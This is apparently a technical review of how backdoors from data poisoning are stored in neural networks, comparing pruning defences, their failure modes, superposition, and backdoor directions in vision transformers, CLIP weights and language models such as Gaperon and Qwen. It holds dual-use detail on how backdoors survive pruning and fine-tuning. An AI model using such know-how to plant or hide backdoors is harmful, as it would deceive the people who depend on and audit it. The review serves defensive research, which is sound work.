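Pruning works best when a defender can find neurons that the backdoor needs and the clean task doesn't. Liu and colleagues looked for them among neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. Later defences use other signs to choose neurons, and they remove many backdoors that the older method misses. But pruning can succeed or fail for several reasons, so these results are weaker evidence of where a backdoor is located than they seem.

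### Neurons that are easily disturbed

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, assume that small changes to a backdoor neuron's weights and bias can set off the backdoor without the trigger. They tested this by slightly changing all the neurons in a network in whatever way most increased its error on clean images. Under changes of the same size, backdoored networks made more errors than clean ones and gave the attacker's label to most of the images they misclassified.

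Their defence, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, uses this sensitivity to choose neurons:

1. Give each neuron a mask value of 1, which multiplies its weights.
2. Change the weights and biases of all neurons by up to 40%, in the direction that increases the error on clean images.
3. Adjust the mask values to reduce a weighted sum of two errors, 0.2 × the error without these changes + 0.8 × the error with them.
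4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then delete every neuron whose mask value has fallen below 0.2.

With 500 clean images, this lowered the average attack success rate of six backdoors in ResNet-18 from 97.6% to 1.2%, and average clean accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. When Wu and Wang left out the changes in step 2, no mask value came close to zero.

They attribute the sensitivity to the changes activating backdoor neurons that are dormant on clean images. This works only for neurons that are close to switching on. The dormant neuron described earlier computes max(0, 0.2*x* + 3*p* − 1). On the brightest clean photograph, the sum is −0.8. Increasing the weight by 40% and shrinking the bias by 40% gives 0.28 − 0.6 = −0.32, so the neuron stays off. With a bias of −0.3, the same changes would raise the sum from −0.1 to 0.1 and switch it on. In deeper layers, the effects of changes to earlier neurons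 add up and may activate a more dormant neuron. But the method can also select neurons that are active on clean images, so its success doesn't show that the deleted neurons were dormant.

### Channels with an unusually strong response

A small patch has to change the network's answer, so some channels probably respond strongly to small changes in the image. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, look for such channels in the weights alone, without any images. The Lipschitz constant of a channel is the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. It is difficult to calculate exactly, but it can't exceed

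‖*w*ₖ‖ × σ(*W*₁) × … × σ(*W*ₗ₋₁),

where *w*ₖ holds the weights of channel *k* in layer *l*, and σ(*W*ᵢ) is the largest factor by which layer *i* can stretch its input. In a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, this bound correlated strongly with the trigger-activated change, a measure that Zheng and colleagues introduced.

The factors for earlier layers are the same for every channel in a layer, so the defence needs only the channel's own weights:

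1. Calculate the stretch factor σ of each channel's weights.
2. Find the mean μ and standard deviation *s* of these factors in each layer.
3. Delete every channel whose factor exceeds μ + *us*, where *u* is usually 3.

On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues' pruning method lowered the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. As they lowered the pruning threshold, the attack success rate generally fell well before clean accuracy did.

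The rule works only if backdoor channels are rare within a layer. Suppose a share *q* of the channels have equally large factors and the rest have equally small ones. The large factors then lie √((1 − *q*)/*q*) standard deviations above the mean. With *u* = 3, the rule deletes them only if *q* is below 10%, however large they are. In a layer of 512 channels, it would miss a backdoor spread evenly over 52 channels.

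### Neurons exposed by unlearning

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, assume that the clean task and the backdoor are largely independent, although they allow for shared neurons. A network should then be able to forget the clean task and keep the backdoor. Their defence has three steps:

1. Train the network to get 500 clean images wrong, until its accuracy on them is no better than guessing.
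2. Freeze the weights and give each filter a mask value between 0 and 1, starting at 1. Adjust the mask values to reduce the error on the same images.
3. Return to the original network and delete the filters with low mask values.

Against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, this method lowered the average attack success rate from 96.3% to 5.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. The average attack success rate was 14.3% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 56.5% after fine-pruning. Both the unlearning and recovery steps were necessary. For a patch backdoor, the attack success rate stayed at 100% without unlearning, and clean accuracy fell to 40.5% without recovery.

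Li and colleagues think that low mask values show where the network has reused dormant backdoor neurons to replace lost clean features. A simpler explanation is that the mask turns down the filters that push images towards the attacker's label, whether or not they were dormant. After unlearning, the network tends to give every clean image that label, and since the mask can only turn filters down, this may be the easiest way to reduce the error.

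All three defences search the whole network, whereas fine-pruning deletes neurons only in the last convolutional layer. Their better results may therefore come partly from searching more layers and not only from a better way of recognizing backdoor neurons.

### Three reasons for failure

A small experiment by Wu and Wang shows that the effect of pruning depends heavily on which layer is pruned. They put a patch backdoor into a digit classifier with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 512 neurons. Before pruning, clean accuracy was 99.3% and the attack success rate was almost 100%. When they pruned only the convolutional layers, deleting two neurons lowered the attack success rate to 0.4% and left clean accuracy at 99.0%. When they pruned only the fully connected layer, the attack success rate was still 4.4% after they deleted 150 neurons, and clean accuracy fell to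 92.5%.

Two neurons before the fully connected layer in the network carried the trigger and mattered little for classifying the digits. Someone who pruned only the fully connected layer would have missed them and might have concluded that the trigger and the digits used the same neurons. Wu and Wang suspect that neurons for simple triggers tend to be in early layers.

A defence can also search the right layers but miss a backdoor because it ranks the neurons badly. Wu and Wang tested their method against a blended trigger, varying the number of steps it took to find the most harmful changes. With one step, it deleted 233 neurons and left an attack success rate of 0.5%. With ten steps, it deleted 296 neurons but left a rate of 31.3%. When the changes were smaller, one step left 65.2% and ten steps left 0.9%. Since the attack was the same each time, these differences come from the method's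 settings.

Results for the same defence also differ from one research group to another. All three papers tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images, and found these attack success rates after the defence:

| Defence and attack | Wu and Wang | Zheng and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning, patch | 5.3% | 3.0% | 15.1% |
| Fine-pruning, blended | 65.4% | 3.2% | 68.2% |
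| Fine-pruning, warping | not tested | 1.0% | 68.9% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning, blended | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning, patch that moves each class to the next | not tested | 86.2% | 6.2% |

Each group trained its own backdoored networks and tuned the defences itself, so the table can't show whether the training or the tuning caused the differences. But a single failure, such as the 86.2%, is weak evidence about where a type of backdoor is located in a network.

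Pruning may also fail because several neurons can each carry the backdoor. Li and colleagues varied the threshold of their method for one patch backdoor. The attack success rate was 95.5% after deleting 11 neurons and 81% after deleting 23. Deleting 41 reduced it to 0.2%, with clean accuracy still at 92.2%. The first deletions may have removed some copies of the trigger's signal but left enough others for the attack to work, or the method may have ranked some less important neurons first. A defender who stopped at 23 would have wrongly concluded that pruning doesn't work on this backdoor.

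### Backdoors that pruning misses

Some attacks make the backdoor resemble the clean task inside the network, for example by making poisoned examples produce much the same internal features as clean images. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, Adversarial Neuron Pruning deleted 199 neurons from a network with such a backdoor, which lowered clean accuracy from 94.7% to 82.0% and still left an attack success rate of 74.8%. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning deleted 155 neurons from the same kind of network and left a success rate of 1.8%, with clean accuracy at 90.9%. The first method's failure therefore doesn't show that the backdoor and the clean task shared neurons, since the second method largely separated them.

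Li and colleagues also tested a backdoored network trained to match the neuron activations of a clean one. Pruning still removed most of the backdoor. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an attack success rate of 24.8%, and their own method left 13.2%.

*Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) describes an attack that lets the attacker choose any class as the target when using the trigger. The paper reports that the attack succeeded 100% of the time in several experiments and easily got past defences designed for a single target class. Adding a separate patch for each class worked less well, because it lowered either clean accuracy or the attack success rate. The attacker controls the whole training process, so this attack, like the pruning-aware one, can't show where ordinary poisoning puts a backdoor.

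Small numbers of poisoned examples cause trouble even for a simple patch. Li and colleagues found the following results after pruning:

| Poisoned images | Adversarial Neuron Pruning: attack success | Clean accuracy | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning: attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 91.6% | 0.2% | 92.2% |
| 2,500 | 1.6% | 78.8% | 0.3% | 90.3% |
| 500 | 75.8% | 59.4% | 5.3% | 84.8% |
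| 250 | 0.0% | 14.4% | 0.0% | 56.3% |

The zero for Adversarial Neuron Pruning in the last row comes from a network with 14.4% accuracy on ten classes, which is nearly useless, so it doesn't count as a success. Li and colleagues give the same explanation as Li, Jiang and Yi, that backdoor neurons are better hidden among clean ones when there is little poisoned data.

The channels may still be separable. Zheng and colleagues tested patch backdoors at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and at every rate their method left an attack success rate of at most 6.4% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points. So, down to about 500 poisoned images, at least part of the difficulty comes from how the other two methods choose neurons. None of these results shows what happens with 250 poisoned images.

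### A backdoor made of timing

The most recent case comes from spiking neural networks, whose neurons add up their inputs over time, fire when the total passes a threshold and then reset. These networks often process recordings from event cameras, which record an event each time a pixel's brightness changes. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) uses a trigger that changes only the timing of these events. In its strongest form, the trigger moves all the events in a recording into one of 16 time steps. The number of events at each pixel stays the same, so adding them up over time gives exactly the same picture with and without the trigger.

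The attack is also clean-label, meaning it alters only recordings that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. Riaño and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, hand gestures and a version of CIFAR-10, using a convolutional network and a transformer for each dataset. They trained each network on clean data first and then on data that included the poisoned recordings. In five of the six settings, at least one form of the trigger worked on every test recording.

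They then applied the first stage of fine-pruning to the second-to-last layer, ranking its neurons by how often they fired on 2,000 clean recordings. They stopped when clean accuracy had fallen by 4 points and did no fine-tuning afterwards. The average results over three runs, with standard errors, were:

| Data | Network | Fall in attack success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | Convolutional | 0 ± 0 |
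| Digits | Transformer | 0 ± 0 |
| Gestures | Convolutional | 25 ± 14 |
| Gestures | Transformer | 0 ± 0 |
| CIFAR-10 version | Convolutional | 12 ± 11 |
| CIFAR-10 version | Transformer | 28 ± 27 |

Riaño and colleagues conclude that the trigger is encoded in neurons that also process clean inputs. They reason that a clean-label attacker never edits the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons it already uses for clean examples.

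An attacker who only poisons data doesn't edit the weights directly, whether or not the labels are correct. The network can still develop dormant backdoor neurons, as happened in the early experiments of Liu and colleagues, where the attackers only supplied data.

Other clean-label backdoors are also easy to prune. Wu and Wang's method reduced the attack success rates of two in image networks to 4.0% and 0.3%, and lowered clean accuracy by about 1 point or less. Correct labels therefore don't necessarily make a backdoor depend on neurons that the clean task needs. Triggers based on timing may differ from visible patterns, but the pruning test can't show that.

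The main weakness of Riaño and colleagues' test is that it covered only one layer, so close to the output that the trigger's signal may already have merged with the ordinary signal for the target class. Separate neurons could still detect the trigger in earlier layers, as in Wu and Wang's digit classifier. Riaño and colleagues also don't report how many neurons they had deleted when they stopped. If they deleted only a small part of the layer, the test provides little evidence about the rest of it.

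The averages also don't show how much the runs differed. A fall of 28 points with a standard error of 27 is about what we would see if attack success fell by some 80 points in one run and hardly at all in the other two. Riaño and colleagues reasonably treat this defence as unreliable, but the result also suggests that the backdoor in one of the three networks may have depended on rarely firing neurons.

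The gesture transformer's loss of clean accuracy after poisoning is weak evidence that its backdoor shares neurons with the clean task. The model reached 93% when trained on clean data alone and 70% after poisoning with the strongest trigger. But it also fell to 68% with another form of the trigger, which only shifted the recording in time and worked on 3% of test recordings. Most of the loss therefore can't come from the backdoor taking over neurons that the clean task needed.

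The test is evidence against a narrower claim, that the backdoor depended on a separate group of rarely firing neurons in the second-to-last layer. In the three settings with no change, the trigger still worked without the neurons deleted before the accuracy limit was reached. Supporting the stronger conclusion would require deleting neurons in every layer and measuring the loss on both tasks, as researchers have done for ResNet-18.

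### What a successful deletion shows

When deleting a few neurons removes a backdoor at little cost to clean accuracy, it is tempting to call them the place where the network stores it. Li and colleagues tried their method on each of the four blocks of layers in one ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, starting from an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 93.4%:

| Block pruned | Neurons deleted | Attack success after | Clean accuracy after |
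|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 | 10.0% | 73.4% |
| Second | 67 | 9.4% | 88.6% |
| Third | 62 | 9.0% | 93.1% |
| Fourth | 55 | 6.5% | 93.6% |

Deleting neurons in any one of the four blocks removed most of the backdoor, so the backdoor can't be located in only one of them. The trigger's signal passes through all the blocks, and interrupting it in any of them stops it. Performance on the clean task fell by 20 points when neurons were deleted in the first block but didn't fall when they were deleted in the last. Whether the backdoor and the clean task appear to share neurons therefore depends on which block we prune.

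Pruning can also remove a backdoor by deleting neurons that the backdoor shares with normal classification. Suppose the score for "airplane" has to rise by 5 points to beat "dog" on a photograph with the patch. A neuron that responds only to the patch adds 3, and a wing neuron that the patch also excites adds 4. Deleting the wing neuron leaves a gain of 3, so the attack fails. If other neurons also respond to wings, the network still recognizes ordinary airplanes, and clean accuracy hardly changes. The wing neuron then looks as if it served only the backdoor, although it was active on every clean airplane.

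## Can a network have spare capacity without spare neurons?

The patch and real wings can excite the same neuron and still be separate signals, as long as other neurons respond to the two in different proportions. Each signal has its own direction, a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons that grows or shrinks as a whole. If clean data produce activity along only some of the possible directions, the layer can represent a trigger along another, even when every neuron is active on clean data.

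### Two busy neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons. A clean feature of strength 3, such as fur, produces activations of (3, 3). A trigger of strength 2 adds (2, −2), so a photograph with both produces (5, 1). The next layer can recover the strength of the fur as half the sum of the activations, (5 + 1)/2 = 3, and the strength of the trigger as half the difference, (5 − 1)/2 = 2.

| Photograph and change | Activations | Fur reading | Trigger reading |
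|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Clean, second neuron deleted | (3, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Triggered | (5, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Triggered, second neuron deleted | (5, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Triggered, direction (1, −1) removed | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |

Deleting the second neuron halves the fur reading on a clean photograph and raises the trigger reading from 0 to 1.5, which might set off the backdoor without a trigger. The last row removes a direction instead. If **a** holds the activations and **d** is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

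**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **d**)**d**.

For (5, 1), the part along (1, −1) is (2, −2). Subtracting it gives (3, 3), which no longer contains the trigger and still has a fur reading of 3.

Both neurons are active on clean photographs and each carries both signals, so deleting either one harms the clean task. But fur produces no activity along (1, −1), so the layer has a spare direction even though it has no spare neuron. In Manoj and Blum's linear theory, the trigger is also at right angles to the clean data, but in input space rather than activation space.

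The separation can break down because a ReLU can't output a negative number. A trigger with a strength of 4 should give (7, −1), but the second neuron outputs 0, so both readings become 3.5 and part of the trigger is counted as fur.

### Why clean training can miss a direction

The example also shows how a backdoor could survive clean fine-tuning without dormant neurons. Suppose the score for "airplane" is 2 × the first activation − 2 × the second. It is 0 for the clean dog and 8 for the dog with the trigger. If the network gives the clean dog a 30% probability of being an airplane, the gradient for each weight is the probability times the activation, or 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights from 2 and −2 to 1.91 and −2.09. Both weights fall by the same amount, so the difference between them is still 4 and the trigger still adds 8 points.

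Zhang, Cheng and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. The network's output on triggered inputs stays the same if small weight changes affect the output roughly linearly and clean training moves the weights at right angles to the gradient of the output on those inputs. The proof does not require any neuron to be silent.

Real networks only approximate this. For a patch backdoor in ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues report an angle of 72° after 10 passes through the data and 79° after 100, and they count about 70° as orthogonal. With millions of weights, though, two random directions would almost always be within a fraction of a degree of 90°. The cosine of 79° is 0.19, so the two tasks still interact. They interact more when the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects or works only on images from one class.

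### More features than neurons

Two neurons have only two directions at right angles to each other, so a third feature has to overlap with the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can nevertheless represent more features than they have neurons, which they call superposition. They trained a network to squeeze five features into two dimensions and recover them. As *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes it, the model computes

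**f**′ = ReLU(WᵀW**f** + **b**),

where **f** holds the strengths of the features, each column of W is the direction of one feature, and **b** holds the biases.

When all five features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, grouped in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

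Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the raw readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 and the ReLU remove all the false readings and leave 0.69 for feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both present, they nearly cancel out, and the only reading left is a false one for feature 2, which lies between them, so the arrangement works only if features rarely occur together.

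Larger layers have far more room because the number of nearly orthogonal directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

A trigger is an extreme case of a rare feature, because clean data never contain it. Its direction can overlap with those of clean features without reducing clean accuracy, as long as clean features alone don't activate that direction enough to set off the backdoor. A network may therefore have room for a trigger even when no direction is completely free, so spare capacity is a matter of degree.

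Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks. Storing a feature is also easier than computing with it. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a network that can compute every task in certain families needs more width than a layer that only stores the results. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

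### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a token. Each block of the network adds its results to these lists. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the others and determines the label. This design doesn't tie a feature to one position in the list, so looking for directions makes more sense than looking for neurons.

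In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) calculated the trigger-activated change at each layer as one vector instead of a score for each neuron. They used vision transformers with 12 blocks, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. The triggers included patches, a blended image, warping and patterns that vary from image to image.

They then tested whether the direction controls the backdoor in the 33 networks with an attack success rate of at least 90%. Adding it to all tokens of clean images produced the attacker's label 93.7% of the time. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the original label 53.8% of the time. When they changed only the class token, the rates fell to 67.6% and 21.3%.

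In a third test, they changed the weights so that no block could write along the direction. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. By this measure, the backdoor depends mostly on one direction that matters little for the clean task.

Average clean accuracy can hide damage to the target class, however. In CIFAR-100, that class makes up 1% of the test images, so a network could lose it completely at a cost of about one point. These are the results for one set of CIFAR-100 networks:

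| Trigger | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | Target-class images recognized, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 78.7% → 0.0% | 81.5% → 81.8% | 91% → 70% |
| Patch (TrojanNN) | 99.7% → 0.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% | 90% → 0% |
| Blended image | 99.5% → 53.9% | 82.5% → 81.9% | 92% → 81% |
| Warping | 75.8% → 0.0% | 71.4% → 70.9% | 75% → 14% |
| Different pattern for each image | 98.0% → 0.1% | 82.3% → 82.8% | 89% → 74% |
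| Altered colours | 98.2% → 0.0% | 71.9% → 71.7% | 73% → 38% |

The paper labels the last column only "recall", but this must mean recall on the target class, because recall over all classes could not be zero at 81.6% accuracy.

The second patch network no longer recognizes any image of the target class, so its attack success rate of zero is no evidence that the trigger had its own direction. The removed direction may have been largely the one for the class itself. The first patch network is better evidence, because it still recognizes most of the target class and gives 80.7% of triggered images their correct label, almost the same as its accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 networks also support the idea that the trigger and class directions are separate. Losing the whole target class would lower their accuracy by about 10 points, but it fell by an average of 1.5.

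Removing one direction wasn't enough for the blended image on CIFAR-100, where more than half of the attack survived. A single fixed vector also couldn't reproduce the full attack in early layers when the trigger varied from image to image. With fixed triggers, the vector worked from the first layers, but that is weak evidence about the network. The vector for all tokens has separate numbers for every position, so adding it in the first layer is much like painting the patch onto the image.

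The effect of adding or subtracting the direction in the class token also depends on the layer. There was generally no effect in the early layers, but further into the network it rose sharply over two or three layers. This rise came earlier for faint triggers, such as warping, than for patches. Karayalçin and colleagues think this is because each token can detect a faint, widespread change by itself, whereas a patch requires detectors for particular positions.

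Directions can also explain how a trigger and a clean task use the same parts of a language model while their signals stay separate. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that a Latin trigger and ordinary French share some attention heads in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal was orthogonal to the direction for French, and simple classifiers still identified the text as English.

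The overlap researchers find depends on how they estimate the direction. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) reports that a backdoor direction in a Qwen model had an overlap of 0.73 with a four-dimensional subspace for refusing requests. The paper then computes the direction from the same response text with and without the trigger, because if the model refuses in one case and complies in the other, a simple average mixes the trigger with everything that differs between the two answers.

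### Backdoor vectors in the weights

A backdoor can also correspond to a direction in the space of all a network's weights. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, once on clean data and once on poisoned data. They subtracted the clean weights from the backdoored ones to get the backdoor vector. As they added more of this vector to the clean model, the attack success rate rose sharply and accuracy on clean inputs stayed stable.

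The vector was spread over many weights. On the Hoyer scale of sparsity, a vector scores 0 if all its entries have the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. On CIFAR-100, the vector for a patch backdoor scored 0.330 and the one for ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.327. If the backdoor had changed only 1% of the weights, all by equal amounts, the score would be about 0.9. A score of 0.33 corresponds to equal changes in about 45% of the weights.

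Some of this spread is probably noise, because two training runs also differ for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues subtracted several clean models from the backdoored one and kept only the weights that differed in the same direction each time. This raised the sparsity to 0.526, which is what a vector would have if about 22% of the weights changed by equal amounts and the rest stayed the same. When they averaged the backdoored model with nine clean ones, the attack succeeded 12.2% of the time with the filtered vector, compared with 0.2% with either the original vector or an equal number of randomly chosen weights. Results varied widely between runs. Even the filtered vector is spread across many weights rather than confined to a small group.

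Subtracting the vector of one trigger only slightly weakens another. Pawlak and colleagues subtracted the vector for a white square from merged models with a different, optimized trigger. The attack success rate fell from 84.0% to 66.8% on a 100-class version of ImageNet and from 27.3% to 20.7% on CIFAR-100. Against the filtered version of the attack, the ImageNet rate fell only from 99.99% to 99.83%.

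Subtraction works much better with the right trigger. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, started from a backdoored CLIP model and didn't need a clean one. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 triggered images with the attacker's label, which strengthened the backdoor, and took the change in the weights as the trigger vector. They then subtracted a multiple of this vector from the backdoored model:

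| Data, patch trigger | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy with backdoor | Accuracy after subtraction | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 62.5% | 88.8% | 85.6% | 99.96% → 0.02% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 61.5% | 74.4% | 70.7% | 91.4% → 1.3% |
| ImageNet | 59.6% | 67.2% | 63.9% | 93.6% → 2.0% |

Across all the attacks on these datasets, subtracting the trigger vector kept about 96% of clean accuracy. But CLIP could already classify many of the images before fine-tuning. On ImageNet, subtraction lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, which is 44% of what fine-tuning had added, so the trigger vector isn't fully separate from the clean task.

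A vector from the ImageNet model also removed the backdoor for the same patch from the SUN397 model, even though the two models had different target labels. The attack success rate fell from 91.2% to 1.0%. The vector must therefore contain information about the trigger itself, besides its link to one label. With a blended trigger, the same transfer lowered clean accuracy by almost 12 points.

Abdelraheem and colleagues found a better trade-off in a larger CLIP model, where subtracting the vector for a patch lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points, compared with 2.4 points in the smaller one. The capacity explanation would predict this if larger models have more room to keep tasks apart, but the two models also differ in other ways.

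### Was the direction free before poisoning?

A backdoor's separate direction in a network may have been in use before the attack. In the two-neuron example, the clean network might have used (1, −1) for grass. Training on poisoned data could have moved grass to other neurons, or dropped it with a small loss of accuracy, and used the direction for the trigger instead. Someone who examined only the final network would find the same activations as if (1, −1) had always been unused. Karayalçin and colleagues measured only networks that already had a backdoor.

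The direction might also have responded to something like the trigger before poisoning. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues found that unpoisoned networks had natural counterparts of most of the 20 types of backdoor they examined. Pawlak and colleagues found that triggers optimized against the original CLIP model already worked on it, while fixed patches worked only after poisoning. They compared the network's output before and after poisoning, which doesn't show whether the network used the direction for clean images.

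A test of that would have to go back to the clean network:

1. Train a network on clean data and save a copy.
2. Continue training one copy on data that include poisoned examples, and another on data with a harmless new pattern that appears equally often.
3. Find the trigger's direction **d** in each layer of the poisoned copy, and the harmless pattern's direction in the other.
4. In the saved clean network, measure how much the activations for clean images vary along each direction. Then remove the direction and measure the loss of accuracy for each class.

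If Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean activations, the variance along **d** is **d**ᵀΣ**d**. In the two-neuron example, this variance is zero if the photographs differ only in fur and positive if grass uses (1, −1). The removal test is also necessary because a direction with little variance can still matter to the output. Random directions would provide a baseline, as they did in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how language models represent the choice of language.

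Both copies have to start from the same saved network. Two networks trained separately can put the same feature in different neurons, so a direction that represents a feature in one may not represent it in the other. Further training can also shift clean features, and the copy with the harmless pattern would show how much they shift without poisoning.

If clean activations barely vary along **d** in the saved network, and removing **d** there harms no class, the backdoor used a direction that the network was not using for clean data. If removing **d** harms the saved network but not the poisoned one, the network stopped using that direction for clean data during poisoned training.
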